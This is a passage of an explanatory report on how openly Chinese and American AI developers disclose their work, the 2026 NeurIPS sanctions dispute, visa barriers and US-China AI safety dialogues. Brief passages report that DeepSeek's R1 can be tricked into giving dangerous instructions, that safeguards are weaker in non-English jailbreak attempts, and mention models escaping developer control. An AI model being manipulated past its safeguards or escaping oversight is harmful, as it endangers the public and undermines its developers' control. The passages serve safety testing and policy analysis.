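The two Chinese companies disclose more about how they built their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much more about risks and safeguards. An engineer in California can therefore learn more about building models from DeepSeek than an engineer in Hangzhou can from OpenAI. A regulator who wants to know how companies test for dangerous abilities can learn more from the American companies. SemiAnalysis later found that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results, which suggests that the gap in safety disclosure hasn't changed much.

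Open weights explain only part of the pattern. The five companies that released their weights scored higher on average than the eight that didn't, but only because of IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, all scored in the bottom half.

Costs are among the details that developers disclose least. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what they had spent on building their model, and they divided their budgets very differently. IBM spent $10 million on a small model, including $2 million on the final pre-training run. Writer spent $7 million to $8 million, about 80% of it on the final run. If DeepSeek's main run, at $5.3 million, was a fifth of its budget, as at IBM, V3 cost about $27 million. If it was four fifths, as at Writer, V3 cost under $7 million. Neither company is a close match for DeepSeek, but the wide range shows that the cost of one training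 run is a poor guide to the total cost of a model.

The scores may be unfair to Chinese companies. Wan and colleagues are all based in the United States and warn that English searches could have missed some disclosures, so a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching. They also had an AI agent research the six companies that hadn't sent in their own reports. For Alibaba, the agent found more than the team on 16 questions and less on another 16. The team was trying to find every disclosure and still missed many, so casual readers must miss far more.

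The study also includes few Chinese companies. Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, and Zhipu didn't reply. The study didn't score Moonshot, whose models have since become some of the strongest open-weight models.

### American laboratories disclose less

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall is artificial, because Wan and colleagues made the questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But companies also became less willing to report on themselves. According to the study's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to do so, but only 30% did in 2025. Some also stopped publishing information they had once given. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

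Companies are most secretive about the information that would be most useful to other developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three points on the 34 questions about data, computing and other resources. Wan and colleagues note that the companies thought to use the most computing disclose the least about it. They suggest that companies see their computing as a competitive advantage and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data.

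A newer example comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could speed up other developers. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion but can't check it for themselves.

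The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so someone who judges American AI by the products on sale will underestimate it. In November 2026, as The Record reported, Anthropic published mathematical results on cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Outsiders can check every step of the proofs by computer, but they cannot examine the model or find out how Anthropic trained it.

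Laws could force some disclosure. The European Union requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties were due to apply from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores in future editions. The rule applies to both Chinese and American developers, but a summary of data sources wouldn't reveal training methods or failed experiments.

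### Is China closing too?

China has restricted one of the main sources for foreigners who study it. In March 2023 the academic database CNKI told universities abroad that from 1 April they would lose access to several of its collections, including dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. CNKI cited new Chinese rules on sending data abroad. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on public Chinese sources, including work by CSET, had helped to prompt wider restrictions.

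If that report is right, officials made some public documents harder to get because foreign analysts had shown how much a careful reader could learn from them. The same could happen to other sources if foreign governments began to read them more systematically.

Most AI researchers in the West probably didn't notice the loss, but it was serious for the few who read Chinese. A doctoral thesis often has room for details that a conference paper leaves out, including what didn't work.

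The evidence that companies are becoming less open is mixed so far. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, while Moonshot withheld the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for only a few weeks. CTV News noted in September 2025 that DeepSeek and its founder had largely disappeared from public view since January, apart from a few product releases. But DeepSeek published its most detailed paper that month, and in 2026 it paid for a public risk assessment of one of its models by Concordia AI.

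Chinese developers have had commercial reasons to be open. Free weights win users for a company that few foreigners know or trust, and publishing helps it recruit. Liang told his interviewer in 2024 that researchers take pride in having others build on their work. These reasons may weaken once a company is famous and has the best model, because it then has more to lose. Six companies appear in all three editions of the index. Of these, OpenAI and Meta were the most transparent when the index began in 2023 and the least transparent by 2025.

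### The arguments about openness

The argument from misuse applies mainly to weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and ban users, but it can't recall a file that people have downloaded. Guo and colleagues admit that R1 can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions, and that its reasoning ability makes those instructions more practical. They warn that further training could weaken its protections. They rate its built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and say that an additional control system makes it much safer. But anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave that system out.

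Defenders of open weights reply that people misuse closed models too, and that outside researchers need the weights to find and fix weaknesses. Open models also help people whom large companies ignore. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava diseases on a phone with no signal. These benefits are real, but they come from fairly modest models, so they don't show that it would be safe to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

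Keeping the best models closed may only delay the danger. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months, on two different measures. That delay helps little unless companies and governments use it to fix software or prepare defences. Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A US ban would not have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their weights.

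The second objection to openness is that it helps rivals catch up. Anthropic cut METR's evidence for this kind of reason. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can argue that everyone is safer if the rivals stay behind. But a less careful company could make the same argument, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which company is more careful.

DeepSeek's history suggests that secrecy protects a lead only briefly. OpenAI explained little about o1, but DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method about four months later. Liang had argued in the 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection when technology changes this fast. However, a few months could matter much more now. If AI is already speeding up research, as METR estimated, a company four months ahead can use its better models to extend its lead.

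A third objection is that, because of the language asymmetry, China gains more than the United States when both publish everything, since its researchers read more of the other side's work. Suppose that researchers in each country publish 100 useful results a year, and that Chinese researchers learn of 80 of the American ones, while Americans learn of 40 of the Chinese ones. If both sides stopped publishing, China would lose 80 results and the United States 40. An American official who cared only about staying ahead would therefore want both to stop.

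The bargain looks worse to anyone who cares about what Americans can do, because Americans would give up 40 useful results. They could also close the gap by reading the other 60, without anyone's permission. The exchange in AI is less one-sided than in this example. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama, then released them for anyone to use, and American developers have built on Chinese models in turn.

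Each of these objections is stronger against some kinds of disclosure than others. Weights can help a criminal and training methods can help a competitor, but it is much harder to see how either could exploit a list of the risks a company tested for, or the total it spent on a model. Security is also less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

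## Conferences, visas and dialogues

Even a developer that wanted to publish everything would leave out things its engineers never wrote down. The sociologist Harry Collins described a case from physics in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). A group in Moscow had reported that its sapphire crystals could vibrate for an exceptionally long time, a useful property for detecting gravitational waves. Western physicists read the papers but couldn't match the results for about 20 years, and some doubted the Moscow measurements. A laboratory in Glasgow succeeded after Russian and Scottish physicists had worked side by side. The Russians passed on details of technique that weren't in the papers, and the Scots saw how carefully their visitors worked.

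AI researchers depend less on visits, because they can often download the code and run it. But they can't learn from the code which other versions failed, or whether experienced colleagues believe the results. People are more likely to talk about these things at a conference. Sometimes attending is the only way to learn that work exists. Labenz, for example, could find no paper for the Shanghai talk on switching off dangerous abilities.

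What people hear in person can also be wrong. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a report from NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, quotes a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance. The student had heard a rumour that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, and thought a Chinese company made more sense if the rumour was true.

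### Effects on citation and collaboration

The best evidence that conferences spread knowledge comes from the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans, which it cancelled at very short notice because of Hurricane Isaac. Participants had already written their papers, so they lost little except the meeting itself. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, Leon and McQuillin compared these papers with ones from other years and from a similar conference that went ahead. They estimate that presenting a paper raises its chance of getting at least one citation within four years by about five percentage points. *Lost in the Storm* (2018), which they wrote with Campos, found that the cancellation made participants about 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant.

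*Intentional and Serendipitous Diffusion of Ideas*, by Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, is closer to AI because it covers 25 computer science conferences. The researchers knew which talks people wanted to see, and they used as a natural experiment the timetable clashes that forced people to miss at least one of those talks. Although the papers were easy to find online, people were more likely to cite one later if its talk had not clashed with another they wanted to see. Free access to the text therefore did not fully replace the talk, probably because a talk makes people spend time on a paper they would otherwise have put off reading.

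None of these studies measured whether conferences help people learn about work from other countries. A researcher from Boston can spend a week at NeurIPS with people from Boston, and Zhao and colleagues reported that Chinese and American researchers there often kept to separate groups. Attending could have a large effect on average and still teach researchers almost nothing about work done abroad.

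### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

NeurIPS nearly excluded many Chinese researchers in 2026. On 23 March the California-based foundation that runs the conference published a handbook for authors, in which it wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. It linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several lists with very different legal effects. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions.

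| American list | Effect | Chinese examples | Could submit under the March handbook | Could submit after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals, or SDNs (Treasury) | Americans can do almost no business with them | About 873 entities | No | No |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Americans can't invest in their shares | Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii | No | Yes |
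| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Suppliers need a licence to send them American technology | Huawei, Harbin Institute of Technology | Only if not on a Treasury list | Yes, unless also an SDN |

The count of 873 comes from *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). Tang wrote that the new rule applied to those on the SDN list. A bulletin from the same news service (Yicai Global, 2026) said it applied to those on the Entity List, which would have shut out several leading universities. An AI-generated digest beside Caixin's article put Huawei and SenseTime on the SDN list. If that were right, the later correction would have made no difference to them. Many researchers probably did not know exactly whom the rule excluded.

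The China Computer Federation (CCF) responded on 25 March. According to Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026), it asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue of recommended venues, which many Chinese universities use to judge publications. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, condemned the rule the next day. On 27 March it stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said papers from the conference would no longer count as representative work in applications for its programmes.

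Some researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to any listed institution, announced that she wouldn't review for NeurIPS that year.

Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS reversed the policy soon after CAST's announcement on the 27th. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers for a link to far more restrictions than it had to follow. This is plausible, since the correction restored the old rule within four days. But the boycott had already begun, so it is unclear from the timing whether the organisers would have acted as fast without it.

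NeurIPS kept the narrower ban. Its *Institutional Eligibility* page still excludes every SDN and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. The page attributes the SDN list to the State Department, but the Treasury maintains it.

CAST also kept its measures. The Wire China reported weeks later that CAST would still not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists. CAST's Chinese statement, printed in Guangming Daily, adds that it will recognise the influence of such papers if the relevant Chinese scientific society has evaluated them. Neither The Wire China nor Baptista mentions this exception, so a foreign organiser who relied on them would have thought the boycott stricter than it was.

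In this dispute, as in one from 2019, an American organisation applied sanctions more broadly than it needed to and quickly retreated when Chinese scientists protested. After the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE told its editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. A professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the CCF suspended cooperation with one of the society's branches. IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that it could use the reviewers.

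A 2004 Treasury decision raises the question of whether even the narrower ban is necessary. According to The Transmitter, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. That decision covered countries, not named organisations, so it doesn't settle what NeurIPS may do for an SDN. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, thinks the organisers should at least say whether they have asked for an exemption.

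### Chinese participation in 2026

Chinese institutions were central to the previous conference. Nikkei Asia reported that about 25,000 people attended in 2025, and that Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked just behind Tsinghua and Google for accepted papers. A student from Toronto visited ByteDance's recruiting booth because they knew of few other companies using AI to speed up scientific discovery.

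NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, and there seems to be no count yet of its Chinese authors or visitors. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was still undecided. But NeurIPS lists a tutorial chair from Peking University and a datasets track chair from the Chinese company Ant Group. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the organising committee, argued that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others" but stayed in the role.

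Most Chinese work would still be public under a boycott, because authors can post it as preprints or send it to another conference. But foreign researchers would lose the chance to question the authors, and some would never come across the papers. Chinese science bodies have approached domestic AI conferences about becoming more competitive, according to The Wire China. If those conferences attract the best Chinese papers but few foreign visitors, researchers elsewhere will need other ways to find out which papers matter.

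Holding NeurIPS at three sites could also keep researchers apart. The 2026 conference has satellites in Atlanta and Paris, and NeurIPS (2026) announced 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta. The 2025 workshops were much more concentrated, with 55 in San Diego and 8 in Mexico City (NeurIPS, 2025). Three sites let more people attend, but if most Chinese researchers go to Sydney and most Americans to Atlanta, fewer of them will meet each other than at a single conference of the same size.

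### Visas and travel costs

Visa problems can stop researchers from presenting accepted papers. Organisers of the Black in AI workshop said that visa refusals and delays kept away about half of the around 200 people they expected at NeurIPS 2018 in Montreal. ICLR chose Ethiopia for 2020 partly because of such problems, but the pandemic forced that conference online. ICLR first met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali, Rwanda.

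General visa statistics suggest how unequal the risk is. In 2024, according to the European Commission, the countries of the Schengen area, which includes France, refused about 15% of short-stay applications worldwide, but about 46% in Nigeria and Ghana and about 55% in Bangladesh. These figures cover tourists and family visitors as well as scientists, who may do better because they have an invitation and a job to return to. Even so, someone in Accra who has to pay for an application and gather documents for a roughly even chance of a visa may not apply. Refusal statistics leave out people who give up before applying, such as Roudi, who has never been to NeurIPS partly because an American visa takes him so long to get.

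Holding a conference elsewhere helps some people more than others. Most Latin Americans can visit Paris without a visa but need one for Atlanta, and in early 2023 people applying for visitor visas in Bogotá waited about two years for a US visa interview. Mexico City was easier for many of them to get to in 2025, although Brazilians and Peruvians needed a visa for Mexico too. Atlanta became even harder for many Africans to get to after President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that suspended visitor visas for Nigerians and several other nationalities.

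Money can be as big an obstacle. *Conference demographics and footprint changed by virtual platforms* (Skiles et al., 2022) studied several conferences that moved online in 2020, including ICLR. It estimated that attending in person typically cost African participants between 80% and 250% of their country's annual output per person, compared with about 3% for Americans. These figures show how expensive a trip is relative to local salaries, not what individuals spend, since universities or sponsors often pay.

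Cheaper travel can directly increase joint research. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé found in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (2020) that collaborations between scientists in two American cities rose by between 30% and 110% after a low-cost airline opened a route between them. These scientists needed no visas and shared a language, so a cheaper flight between Lagos and Sydney would probably increase collaboration less.

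### Regional meetings

Researchers who can't easily travel to the large conferences have founded their own. The Deep Learning Indaba drew about 300 people to Johannesburg in 2017, after its founders noticed that African institutions were almost absent from NeurIPS. It now meets in a different African country each time. Khipu, a similar meeting for Latin America, began in Montevideo in 2019. Both combine teaching with research talks and invite speakers from leading foreign laboratories, who learn what people in the region are working on.

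The clearest result of such a meeting is Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages that grew out of the Indaba. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto and colleagues, 2020) describes how its members, some without formal training, built datasets and translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages. Much of the African research missing from the citation counts had never been done, and people who met at a conference did some of it. They might have found each other online anyway, and nobody has compared them with similar researchers who didn't attend.

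Regional meetings could also deepen the separation if outsiders ignore them. NeurIPS's *Australasian AI Research Gatherings* (2026) encouraged people travelling to Sydney to stop on the way at a conference in Auckland or at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in Melbourne, which ended two days before NeurIPS began. Adding a stop is cheaper than making a separate trip, but someone whose employer pays for one trip a year has no similar way to add the Indaba or Khipu.

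### Limits on travel from China

Chinese researchers can face restrictions from their own government too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States unless they had to. Those who went were told to report their plans beforehand and to brief officials afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive as leverage.

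If the report is right, Chinese officials will receive an account of what each traveller learned, but travellers who expect a debriefing are likely to speak carefully, so the people they meet may hear less. The rules apparently apply to prominent people, so they may not affect a doctoral student presenting a poster. There is no public data on how many trips the rules have prevented.

The founders of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents, reportedly faced a separate restriction. ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), a machine-generated news summary, links this restriction to the NeurIPS boycott. But the Manus dispute concerned the company's sale to Meta, so it is weak evidence about conference travel.

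Americans also hold back. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The chilling effect that made American teams with Chinese members less likely to cite Chinese papers may also prevent visits that no rule forbids.

### Unofficial dialogues and joint reports

Dialogues bring together far fewer people than conferences, but some of those people advise governments. In an unofficial dialogue, often called Track 2, experts from different countries talk without representing their governments. In other efforts, participants write a joint report or test the same models.

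| Effort | Who took part | Languages | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Senior scientists and policy experts, mainly Chinese and Western | Statements in English and Chinese | Shared warnings and "red lines" |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | About 100 experts, with a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | English, with translated summaries | A review of evidence on risks |
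| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Over 100 people from 11 countries | English | A list of research priorities |
| Joint testing by national institutes, since 2024 | Members of an international network, without China | Ten languages in one exercise, reports in English | New test results and methods |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The discussions are private, and the statements contain almost nothing new to a well-read specialist. Their main news was that prominent people in China and the West had signed the same text. A Western official could learn from the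 signatures that some serious Chinese scientists worried about losing control of AI.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is far more detailed. It summarises existing research, so it mostly collects what people could have read elsewhere if they had the time and the languages. It could still reduce blind spots, particularly in governments that can't afford their own specialists, but how much depends on what its writers read. If they relied mainly on English papers, they would pass on the gaps in that literature to every government that uses the report. Counting the report's Chinese-language references would be an easy way to check for this.

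Researchers wrote the Singapore Consensus after a one-day meeting held alongside ICLR in April 2025. Participants came from American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua. The Consensus sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which rivals gain from sharing results, much as competing aircraft makers gain from knowing why a plane crashed. Researchers can learn from it which problems others think important, but it doesn't include the results of their work.

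Joint testing has produced new information. Singapore led an exercise in which institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, especially against deliberate attempts to get around them. The testers also found that they couldn't rely on an AI model to grade the answers without human checks. Speakers of each language caught mistakes that an English-speaking team would have missed. China does not belong to the institutes' network, so the Mandarin results came from testers elsewhere.

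### Official talks between the United States and China

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically about AI. They issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is the most specific AI commitment the two governments have made to each other.

The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations in September 2026. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that economic officials met in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit, and discussed a channel for AI concerns. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) attributed the proposal to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called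 the meeting the first AI dialogue within the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the countries had agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

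A working channel would let each government warn the other of an incident before anyone had published it, which no other dialogue described here does. Using the channel would be much harder than agreeing to it, because the officials would first have to settle what counts as an incident. A Chinese official could use the same word, *anquan*, when discussing the danger of a model escaping its developer's control and the danger of an ordinary hack. Each government would also have to admit a problem to its main rival, possibly before its own public knew.

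### Objections to dialogues

Critics doubt that the people who attend dialogues hold typical views. Scientists who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it, and people who speak good English are easier to invite, so their agreement shows little about what most Chinese or American researchers think. Organisers can reply that they want influential participants, not typical ones, and someone like Yao has access to Chinese officials. But an American participant could come home wrongly believing that Yao's views are common in Chinese companies.

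The statements are also so general that signatories can agree without meaning the same thing. For example, they can promise that AI must stay under human control without specifying how to test for that. Defenders of the dialogues say that the useful exchange happens in the conversations, and that everyone has to be able to sign the public text. This may be true, but outsiders can't check whether the participants learned anything from each other.

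Governments worry more that sharing safety research will give away sensitive knowledge. Explaining how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal how to make one, and work on controlling models can also make them more useful. In *Keep your enemies safer*, a study of nuclear safety technology, Ding argues that the danger depends on how complex the technology is. American officials could tell the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, because Soviet engineers needed only the basic idea to develop their own. More complex safety systems require engineers from both sides to work closely together, which may reveal information that neither government wanted to share.

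*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It identifies shared protocols and methods for verifying that countries keep an agreement as relatively promising subjects for cooperation. Both sides have to understand a verification method for it to work, so keeping it secret would defeat its purpose. However, the safest subjects to discuss are often those on which participants can already read the most, so discussing them may teach participants less.

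Some historical evidence suggests that private talks can change minds. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists at the Pugwash conferences helped persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. The two governments limited such defences by treaty in 1972. But Soviet officials had also heard the argument from the American government and could read it in print, so it is hard to say how much the meetings added, even in this well-studied case.

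No published study seems to have measured what participants in an AI dialogue learned. Organisers could measure this without revealing anything confidential, by asking participants the same factual questions about the other country's research and policies before and after the meeting. They could also check whether participants later cited or contacted each other more than similar people who were invited but couldn't come.
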